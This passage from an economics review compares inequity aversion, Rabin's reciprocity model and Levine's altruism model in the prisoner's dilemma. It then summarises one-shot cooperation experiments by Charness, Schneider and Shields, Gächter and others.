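Fehr and Schmidt reach a similar conclusion for public goods games and compare it with the final rounds of earlier experiments, where 73% of participants contributed nothing. They chose final rounds because players had learned the game by then, and they acknowledge that their model does not explain how behaviour changes before the final round.

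If one player sees the other's choice before moving, a second mover with a high enough β answers cooperation with cooperation, so even a selfish first mover may cooperate. In the 5-4-2-0 game, a first mover who expects 70% of second movers to respond this way gets 2.8 on average by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

### Repaying kindness

Inequity aversion depends only on the outcome. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, makes the weight depend on what the other player seems to intend. Rabin first measures how kind a player is being, given what they believe the other will do:

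kindness = (payoff given to the other − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff they could give − lowest payoff they could give).

The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs the player could give the other, excluding outcomes that both would want to change. If the player cannot affect the other's payoff, kindness is zero.

Suppose Column cooperates in the 6-4-1-0 game. Row can give Column 4 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so the equitable payoff is 2. Cooperating has a kindness of (4 − 2)/4 = 1/2, and defecting has a kindness of −1/2. If Column defects, Row can give Column 6 or 1, and the kindness values are again 1/2 and −1/2, as they are in every prisoner's dilemma.

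A player's utility is then

own material payoff + the other's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

If the other is kind, being kind in return raises this utility, and if the other is unkind, being kind lowers it. The 1 in the brackets doesn't affect the player's choice. Rabin includes it so that being treated badly hurts even someone who takes revenge. Filling in the kindness values gives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
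|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R + 3/4 | S − 3/4 |
| **Defect** | T + 1/4 | P − 1/4 |

Rabin's model usually requires a new kind of game theory, because a player's utility depends on what they think the other player expects of them. A player who defects expecting cooperation may have a different motive from one who defects expecting defection. But in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is equally unkind in both cases, so an ordinary payoff table is enough.

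Defecting against a defector is better than cooperating by P − S + 1/2, so mutual defection is always an equilibrium. Cooperating is a best response to a cooperator only if the temptation, T − R, is at most 1/2. In the 6-4-1-0 game, the temptation is 2, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Rabin multiplies all the payoffs by X to vary the stakes. The temptation becomes 2X, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if X is at most 1/4. In the 5-4-2-0 game, the temptation is X, so X can be at most 1/2.

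Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, check every outcome of a dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They find the same limit of 1/4, since the temptation, T − R, is again 2. They also confirm that one-sided defection is never an equilibrium, because the cooperator would rather defect, both for the money and to hurt an unkind opponent. Rabin proves more generally that no equilibrium has one kind player and one unkind one.

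### Why the stakes matter

Kindness in this model always lies between −1 and 1/2, however much money is involved. Returning a cooperator's kindness is worth 1/2 to a player whether it gives the cooperator 4 cents or $4,000, while the gain from defecting grows with the stakes. If all the payoffs are multiplied by X, returning the kindness is equivalent to putting a weight of 1/(2X(R − S)) on the cooperator's payoff. In the 6-4-1-0 game, this weight is 1/8 at X = 1 and reaches the threshold of 1/2 only when X falls to 1/4. With a fixed weight or with inequity aversion, multiplying all the payoffs by the same number does not change the equilibria.

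Rabin intended this, arguing that most people would turn down 10 cents out of $1 but accept $1 million out of $10 million. The limits of 1/4 and 1/2 can't be read as dollar amounts, because Rabin doesn't specify the unit in which payoffs and kindness are comparable. Raising the stakes plausibly has the effect he describes, but that effect may be weak over the range that experimenters can afford. Fehr and Schmidt report that offers and rejections in the ultimatum game follow the same pattern even when the sum is worth three months' income.

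Smaller stakes also make cooperation less risky. At X = 1/8, a player in the 6-4-1-0 game needs to be 71% sure that the other will cooperate. This threshold falls towards 50% as X approaches zero but never goes below it, so players who repay kindness, like those who dislike inequality, need to think cooperation more likely than not.

Rabin argues that ordinary altruism can't explain why people in a prisoner's dilemma sometimes both cooperate and sometimes both defect. He is right about his example, the 6-4-1-0 game, but not about games where fear exceeds temptation. In the 5-4-2-0 game, for instance, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria for altruists with a fixed weight.

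To isolate the role of intentions, suppose Column has to cooperate. In Rabin's model, Column's kindness is then zero, so Row feels no gratitude and defects whatever the stakes. An inequity-averse Row would still cooperate if β were at least 1/3, and an altruistic Row would if w were at least 1/2. Rabin concedes that Row's complete indifference is too extreme and results from leaving ordinary altruism out of the model.

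### A general form

Segal and Sobel, in *Tit for Tat*, give conditions under which a player's preferences take the form

own payoff + weight × the other's payoff,

where the weight depends on how the player expects the game to go. Someone can then be altruistic when expecting cooperation and spiteful when expecting defection. Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*, add a condition under which the weight rises exactly when the other's behaviour is nicer, and leave open what counts as nice. They show that Rabin's model is a special case. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, their formula for Rabin's weight gives 1/(2(R − S)), as above with X = 1.

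They also propose a different measure, in which the other player is nicer the more they allow one to earn. The weight is

λ × (the most one could earn, given the other's action − a fair payoff) / (highest − lowest payoff in the game),

where λ sets the strength of the motive. If the fair payoff is R, the weight is λ(T − R)/(T − S) against a cooperator and λ(P − R)/(T − S), a negative number, against a defector. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if λ is at least (T − S)/(R − S), which is 5/4 in the 5-4-2-0 game and 3/2 in the 6-4-1-0 game. Unlike Rabin's weight, this one doesn't shrink as the stakes grow, so reciprocity as such does not require small stakes.

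### Caring more about altruists

Levine proposes that people respond to what the other player is like, rather than to whether a particular action was fair. Each player has a coefficient a between −1 and 1, and player i's weight on player j's payoff is

(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ),

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, this is a fixed weight. At λ = 1, the other's coefficient counts as much as one's own. Players don't know each other's coefficients but can draw conclusions from what the other does.

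Levine estimates the coefficients from the last of ten rounds of an ultimatum experiment in four countries, with $10 to divide. The 130 demands fall into three groups:

| Amount the proposer demanded | Share of proposers | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% |
| About $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

Levine treats these as the demands of altruistic, "normal" and spiteful players. A fixed weight can't fit the table. It can explain why only 65% accepted a demand for $7 only if normal players are indifferent between accepting $3 and rejecting it, which requires 3 + 7w = 0, or a weight of −3/7. But proposers with that weight would value demanding $7 at 3.71 and demanding $6 at 3.43, so they would not have asked for $6. With λ above zero, normal players can be less spiteful and still reject some demands for $7, because the demand shows that the proposer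 is spiteful.

Several sets of numbers fit these data, and Levine picks λ = 0.45, with coefficients of −0.9 for the spiteful 20% and −0.22 for the normal 52%. The altruists' coefficient comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take most of a growing pot or to pass. At the last move, a player could keep $3.20 and leave $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the other got $6.40. Some passed, though fewer than the 28% who should be altruists, so Levine assumes that altruists were indifferent:

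3.20 + 0.80a = 1.60 + 6.40a,

which gives a = 2/7, or about 0.29. The formula then produces these weights:

| | Towards an altruist | Towards a normal player | Towards a spiteful player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist (28%)** | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| **Normal (52%)** | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| **Spiteful (20%)** | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

Suppose first that players know each other's types. Only pairs of altruists, about 8% of random pairs, have weights high enough to matter in the example games. In the 5-4-2-0 game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for them, but each must be almost 90% sure that the other will cooperate. The 6-4-1-0 game becomes Chicken for them. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, they defect, because their weight of 0.29 is below c/b, which is 1/3.

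If the players are strangers, an altruist's average weight on the other player is only 0.13, and everyone defects in all three games. Altruists would cooperate with strangers in a donation game only if the benefit were more than seven times the cost, and nobody else would cooperate at all.

### How well Levine's estimates travel

Levine's estimates also predict play well in the earlier moves of the centipede game, which he did not use to fit them. Players lost about 1.5 cents per game on average by departing from the model's best choices, compared with 14.5 cents if one assumes that everyone is selfish. In a market experiment where nine buyers bid for one item, selfishness already explained the results, and the model makes the same prediction because the buyers could hardly affect each other's total earnings.

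The model fits less well in a public goods experiment with four versions. It predicts that altruists will contribute in two of them, where total contributions were 29% and 24% of the maximum, close to the 28% of players who are altruists. In another version, contributions were 7%, which Levine can explain only if some altruists have coefficients well above the average. Most contributors also gave only part of their money, whereas the model implies that people give everything or nothing.

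Two other results count against the model. People give money away in dictator games, where one player decides whether to share a sum with another, but nobody with a weight below 1 should. The model also implies far too much spite. The spiteful 20% have a weight of −0.53 even towards an altruist, so they should pay 50 cents to destroy anything over about 94 cents of the altruist's money. Destruction was much cheaper in Bauer and colleagues' experiments, yet fewer than 20% of those deciding alone paid for it. Levine acknowledges a similar lack of spite in a one-shot experiment with four players and suggests that people may retaliate for what others do, not only for what it reveals about them, which would favour Rabin's approach.

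### Telling the models apart

A player's choices never reveal an exact weight when there are only two actions, as Segal and Sobel point out for games of this size, but the choices do limit the possibilities. For example, someone who matches the other player's known choice in the 6-4-1-0 game can't have a fixed weight.

All three models can produce this pattern, although Levine's would need more altruistic players than the estimates allow. Separating them takes a change in how the partner came to act, or in what the player knows about the partner:

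| Model | How the weight differs from a fixed one | Telling observation |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Positive when ahead, negative when behind | In the 6-4-1-0 game, a player matches the partner's action even when a random device chose it |
| Rabin | Positive towards a kind partner, negative towards an unkind one, and smaller at higher stakes | A player cooperates with a partner who chose to cooperate, but not with one who had no choice, and stops cooperating when the stakes rise |
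| Levine | Rises with the partner's believed altruism | A player gives more to a partner who has no move to make after learning that this partner was generous to someone else |

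## What people do in one-shot experiments

Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a prisoner's dilemma exactly once, with an anonymous partner and for real dollars. T was 7, P was 2 and S was 1 in every session, while R was 3, 4, 5 or 6. Selfish players would defect in all four versions, but many people cooperated:

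| R | Players | Threshold against a cooperator | Cooperated | Average guess of the cooperation rate | Cutoff weight if beliefs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 2 | 23% | 32% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 98 | 1 | 34% | 43% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 83 | 1/2 | 51% | 48% | 0.34 |
| 6 | 86 | 1/5 | 60% | 58% | 0.20 |

The threshold against a defector is 1/5 throughout. The upper threshold at R = 3 is 2, so cooperating is dominant there only for someone who cares more than twice as much about their partner as about themselves. Charness and colleagues give this threshold as 1/2, but that is the value for R = 5.

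The last column comes from the cutoff formula for players who don't know each other's weights, assuming they correctly predict how many others will cooperate. Everyone with a weight above the cutoff should cooperate. If the four groups have the same mix of weights, 23% of people have a weight above 0.40 and 34% have one above 0.39. About a tenth of people would therefore need a weight between 0.39 and 0.40, and another sixth would need one between 0.34 and 0.39. It is hard to see why people's concern for strangers would cluster like this.

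Sampling error makes the problem less serious. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the true rates for R = 3 and R = 4 could easily be 27% and 31%. The cutoffs would then be 0.43 and 0.37, with only 4% of people between them.

The R = 6 version is easier to interpret because it is a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff. Beliefs shouldn't matter there, so 60% of the players should have weights above 1/5. Levine's estimates and Fehr and Schmidt's both imply that strangers would all defect, so both predict far too little cooperation here.

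Cooperation rises with R, as altruism predicts, but this is weak evidence for altruism in particular. Charness and colleagues list several other theories that predict the same rise, including reciprocity, concern for whoever gets least, and habits that people bring from repeated games.

### What players expect

After choosing, each player guessed what percentage of people had cooperated and earned $3 for a guess within five points. Cooperators guessed much higher rates than defectors:

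| R | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 35% |
| 5 | 65% | 30% |
| 6 | 68% | 43% |

The cutoff formula alone predicts the reverse in the first three versions, because temptation exceeds fear in them. At R = 3, someone with the cooperators' average guess needs a weight of 0.67 to cooperate, while someone with the defectors' average guess needs only 0.44. At R = 6, beliefs should make no difference under the formula, yet the gap is 25 points.

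A fixed weight can still fit this pattern if people assume that others resemble them, because altruists will then expect more altruism. Players may also have adjusted their guesses to justify what they had just done. To see what people expect when they have no choice of their own to justify, Charness and colleagues asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates. Their average guess also rose with R, from 46% to 63%, so people do expect the payoffs to affect cooperation.

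An extra dollar of R raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points, but by only about 3 after controlling for players' guesses, test scores, age and sex. Much of the effect of R may therefore come from changing what players expect, though this can't be settled if their choices also influenced their guesses.

Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that payoffs changed cooperation with almost no change in beliefs. They gave 150 students at a private Californian university six dilemmas, including the versions with R = 3, 4 and 6, and gave no feedback until the end. Across those three versions, cooperation rose from 29% to 36% to 50%, while the average cooperation rate that students expected was 52%, 55% and 55%. With those beliefs, the cutoff weights are 0.75, 0.53 and 0.20. The students' weights can then be spread widely and no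 longer need to fall in a narrow band near 0.39 to explain the results.

### Temptation, fear and the gain from cooperating

The cutoff for a player who thinks cooperation and defection equally likely is the weight at which cooperating becomes risk-dominant. It can be rewritten as

w = ((T − S) − (R − P)) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The minimum weight this player must put on the other's payoff to cooperate falls as the ratio (R − P)/(T − S) rises. Anatol Rapoport proposed this ratio in 1967 as an index of how much cooperation to expect in a dilemma. Ranking dilemmas by his index therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how little altruism such a player needs to cooperate.

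In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight dilemmas with R fixed at 500 points. T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S ranged from 20 to 180. In their first main study, students at the University of Nottingham and workers on Amazon's online labour market Mechanical Turk each played all eight games without feedback. The analysis covers 154 students and 119 workers. In the second study, 1,609 workers each played one of the games.

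The student results line up well with those from the two Californian experiments. This table gives the share who cooperated, grouped by the weight that a player with even beliefs would need:

| Weight needed | Charness and colleagues | Schneider and Shields | Gächter and colleagues, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 50% | – |
| 0.26 to 0.33 | 51% | – | 45% to 49% |
| 0.41 to 0.50 | 34% | 36% | 36% to 38% |
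| 0.62 to 0.77 | 23% | 29% | 28% to 38% |

A single distribution of weights could roughly produce all these rates, with about half of the students above 0.3, a little over a third above 0.45, and more than a quarter above 0.7. These figures treat players as thinking cooperation and defection equally likely, which is only an approximation, especially for Charness and colleagues' players at R = 3, who on average expected 32% of players to cooperate.

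The online workers were less sensitive to the payoffs. Among those who played a single game, 53% to 64% cooperated when an altruist would need to put a weight of less than 0.45 on the other player's payoff to do so, and 47% to 56% cooperated when the weight needed was above 0.6. For altruism to explain this, about half of them would need to value a stranger's money at more than 60% of their own.

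Gächter and colleagues chose the payoffs so that they could separate three influences: the temptation relative to T, the fear relative to P, and the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, relative to R. Changing one of these while holding the others fixed had the following average effects on cooperation, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect on the weight needed with even beliefs | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
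|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fear (lower S) | +0.06 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| More temptation (higher T) | +0.11 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Less gain from mutual cooperation (higher P, with S raised in proportion) | +0.34 | −10 | −5 | −8 |

Using regressions, Gächter and colleagues found that the gain from mutual cooperation mattered in both studies, that temptation mattered only to people who played all eight games, and that fear had no significant effect. They suggest that temptation stands out more when people see it change from game to game. They think fear had a weak effect because it matters only to players who expect defection, and most of those players want to defect anyway.

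The weighted game offers another explanation. When S is lower, an altruist earns less by cooperating with a defector but does more harm by defecting on a cooperator. These effects partly cancel, so the weight needed rises by only 0.06. The weighted game also correctly predicts that raising P will matter most for the students and for the workers who played once. It doesn't predict that the workers who played eight games would respond twice as strongly to temptation.

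Earlier studies disagree about the effect of fear. Gächter and colleagues report that temptation reduced cooperation more than fear did in a 2001 experiment by T. K. Ahn, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, who varied only T and S. Altruists would respond this way if they thought the other player was more likely than not to cooperate. But players in that experiment learned the result of each game before playing the next, which also affected their choices.

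Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion from 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. An index of the risk of cooperating while the other player defects best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained differences between finitely repeated ones. Mengel also found that, on average, women cooperated more than men when this risk was low and less when it was high, but there was no difference overall.

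Gächter and colleagues reanalysed Mengel's 73 one-shot and randomly matched games and found that the effect of the risk index depended on which games they included. Across all 73, a rise of 0.1 in the index went with 2.6 points less cooperation. They then excluded games that were not strict prisoner's dilemmas and games in which one player defecting alone gave at least as large a total payoff as mutual cooperation. In the remaining 36 games, the effect was 0.5 points and indistinguishable from zero. The gain from mutual cooperation had a similar effect in both analyses, about 3 points for each 0.1.

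### When the other player's choice is known

A player who already knows what the other has done doesn't have to guess, so their choice is a direct test of their weight. Schneider and Shields asked their students what they would do as second mover if the first mover cooperated, and what they would do if the first mover defected:

| R | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Would cooperate with a cooperator | Would cooperate with a defector |
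|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/5 | 30% | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 39% | 5% |
| 6 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 57% | 4% |

A fixed weight can't explain these answers. In all three games, anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator should also be willing to cooperate with a defector, but hardly any students cooperated with a defector. At R = 6, more than half of the students answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, which fits a fixed weight only if the weight is exactly 1/5. At R = 3, 30% gave up $4 to raise a cooperator's payoff by $2, while only 6% gave up $1 to raise a defector's by $5.

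Inequity aversion fits these results much better. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player returns cooperation in these games if β, their dislike of being ahead, is at least (7 − R)/6. Fehr and Schmidt's estimates of β imply that about 40% of people will do so at R = 4 and about 70% at R = 6. The observed rates were 39% and 57%. The model also correctly predicts that almost nobody cooperates with a defector.

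Inequity aversion has more trouble explaining simultaneous choices. Half of the students cooperated at R = 6 without knowing their partner's choice, although on average they thought cooperation only slightly more likely than defection. An inequity-averse player cooperates only when more than 50% sure that their partner will too, and usually needs to be a good deal surer than that. One possible reason for the students' choices is that uncertainty itself makes people more generous. Hashidate cites a 2025 paper by Chen and Zhong, which found that people can behave more morally when they are uncertain.

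Another of Schneider and Shields' games kept T, P and S the same but paid one player 4 and the other 6 for mutual cooperation. An altruist in the role that gets 4 has more reason to cooperate than in the game that paid both players 4, because cooperating raises a cooperating partner's payoff by 5 instead of 3. The threshold against a cooperator therefore falls from 1 to 3/5. Yet cooperation in this role fell significantly, from 37% to 24%, which suggests that many students disliked ending up with less than their partner.

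The experiment also included the R = 4 game with every payoff multiplied by five. Cooperation fell from 36% to 30% when players chose simultaneously, and from 39% to 37% among second movers responding to a cooperator. Fixed weights and inequity aversion predict no change, which is close to these results, while Rabin's model predicts a much larger fall. But the students were paid for only one randomly chosen game, which may have made the higher stakes less noticeable.

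### Contests between models

*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compared six models using the choices of 96 students in Zurich. Each student chose an action as first mover and a response to each possible action as second mover, then estimated how others would respond. As second movers, 47% always defected, 38% matched the first mover's choice, 9% always cooperated and 6% did the opposite of the first mover.

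The researchers then calculated what share of the students made choices that each model could explain, given those students' own beliefs:

| Model | Share of students it can explain |
|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% |
| Altruism with a fixed weight | 44% |
| Inequity aversion | 60% |
| Concern for total welfare that depends on who is ahead | 82% |
| Reciprocity | 83% |
| Alger and Weibull's moralist | 83% |

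These shares favour flexible models, since a model that allowed every choice would score 100%. The moralist model has one adjustable parameter, the welfare model two and the reciprocity model three. Miettinen and colleagues ran eight comparisons that corrected for flexibility. The welfare and reciprocity models were usually among the best, though the moralist or inequity aversion model beat them in some. Jörgen Weibull, who co-wrote this study, also helped develop the moralist model.

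A moralist can match the first mover's choice because they imagine both players following the same plan, which covers both roles. If the plan is to cooperate first and then match the other player, both always cooperate. The planned response to a defector never affects this imagined outcome, so the moralist can defect in that case to protect their own payoff. An altruist who puts a fixed weight on the other player's payoff has no such reason to treat cooperators and defectors differently.

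Schneider and Shields compared models by how probable the observed choices were under each, with scores closer to zero being better. Selfishness scored −1,694, a weight between 0 and 1 on the other player's payoff scored −1,399, and inequity aversion scored −1,102. They also fitted a population with four types of player: selfish, altruistic, inequity-averse, and concerned for whoever gets least. Removing the altruists hardly changed the score, from −973 to −974, while removing the inequity-averse players lowered it to −1,027.

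Van Leeuwen and Alger's *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* allows the same person to have several motives. It found that two or three types described the participants well, all of which combined some of the moralist's concern with a dislike of being ahead, a dislike of being behind, or both. A model with only one of these motives could therefore fit a group's average behaviour but misdescribe most of its members.

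### People who give half

Most experiments offer only two actions, which hides some of the differences between people. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) gave each of 308 Mechanical Turk workers 10 cents and let them transfer any amount of it to a partner. The researchers multiplied transfers by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, and each person decided once, with one multiplier.

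A player with a fixed weight w should transfer everything if w is above c/b and nothing if it is below. For the five multipliers, c/b is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/10. Overall, 52% of the workers gave everything and 22% gave nothing, but 19% gave exactly half. Higher multipliers led more people to give everything and fewer to give nothing, as expected if players have such weights. Each unit added to the multiplier raised the odds of giving everything by about 11%. The multiplier had no detectable effect on the share who gave half.

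Workers who gave half mentioned fairness in 24% of their explanations, uncertainty about whether their partner would cooperate in 22%, a compromise between generosity and self-interest in 16%, and an expectation that their partner would give half in 15%. Capraro and colleagues conclude that many were following simple rules of thumb. Giving half doesn't generally equalise the payoffs, because the recipient gets a multiple of the amount given and also makes a transfer. Inequity aversion could lead someone to give half if they expected their partner to do the same, but it doesn't explain why half was so much more common than any other intermediate amount.

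Fixed weights also don't fully explain how group size affects cooperation. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, let people pay 10 cents to give 30 cents to one partner in a two-player game, or to split 30 cents among ten others in an eleven-player game. The threshold is 1/3 in both games because the total benefit to others is the same, but the 78 people in the larger game cooperated less than the 75 in the two-player game. In a separate public goods game, where the benefit each member received from a contribution did not depend on group size, people contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of four. Fixed weights do predict that result, because each contribution benefits more people in a larger group.

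### Does measured generosity predict cooperation?

If altruism explains cooperation, people who are more generous in other tasks should cooperate more. Schneider and Shields measured generosity by having students make 15 choices about how to divide money with another person, which gave each student a score called social value orientation. The correlation between this score and cooperation in their dilemmas was 0.49, so the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in cooperation between students. The correlation between beliefs and cooperation was weaker, at 0.26.

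Capraro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between transfers in their dilemma and giving in a dictator game with a new partner. Almost everyone who gave in the dictator game had cooperated in the dilemma, but many cooperators gave nothing in the dictator game. This difference is consistent with altruism, because the dilemma multiplied each cent transferred and the dictator game did not. An altruist gives in the dictator game only if they place a weight of at least 1 on the recipient's payoff.

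Both experiments measured generosity after the dilemma in the same session, so participants' wish to appear consistent could have strengthened the correlations. Hashidate cites a 2021 study by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues that found people's preferences about dividing money were stable across games and over time, which makes it less likely that this wish fully explains the correlations. But the correlations show only that more generous people cooperate more, not that they compare a weight with the thresholds. A stronger test would estimate each person's weight from one task and use it to predict which dilemmas that person cooperates in.

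### Confusion, habits and norms

Some cooperators may not understand that defecting pays more. Isler, Gächter and colleagues tested this in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021), with 3,653 people in one-shot public goods games for groups of four. In one version, each member could contribute up to 10 tokens to a common pool. In the other, the tokens were already in the pool and each member could withdraw up to 10. Only 44% of people in the first version and 62% in the second identified the choice that would earn them the most.

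Confusion was therefore common, but it accounted for little of the cooperation. People who knew which choice would earn them the most still left or put an average of 6.1 tokens in the pool, compared with 6.6 for those who didn't know. Those who understood what was best for the group contributed an average of 7.0 tokens, compared with 5.1 for those who didn't. Other experiments support this. Capraro and colleagues excluded anyone who failed questions about the payoffs, and 78% of the rest gave something. Among Charness and colleagues' players, cooperation was about 3 percentage points higher for each extra 100 points on the SAT, a university admission test.

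Some choices look careless. In Gächter and colleagues' first study, about a third of participants at least once cooperated in a game where the gain from mutual cooperation was low but defected in the matching game where it was high. The workers who played only one game tended to expect their partner to choose whichever option was labeled A, although the researchers assigned the labels at random. This inattention may be one reason the payoffs affected those workers so little.

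Selfish people may also cooperate out of habit, because cooperation usually benefits them in everyday life, where they meet the same people again. If so, they should cooperate more when they have little time to think. Isler and colleagues found no effect of a 10-second limit. With a 5-second limit, people contributed slightly less than those who had to wait before answering, 6.2 tokens compared with 6.5. The only support for the habit theory came from the version where people added tokens to the pool, in which 0.8% of those under the 5-second limit contributed nothing, compared with 4.8% of those who had to wait.

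Norms may matter more. The two versions of the public goods game have identical payoffs, so a fixed weight predicts identical behaviour. But people left about half a token less in the pool when withdrawing than they put in when contributing. They also considered it more acceptable to withdraw everything than to contribute nothing. In both versions, people who thought the selfish choice more acceptable cooperated less.

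Isler and colleagues also asked participants how much they would contribute for different amounts contributed by others, and how much they expected others to contribute. Together, the two answers predicted the level of cooperation in both versions. Most people wanted to contribute more when others did, just as second movers were ready to cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector.
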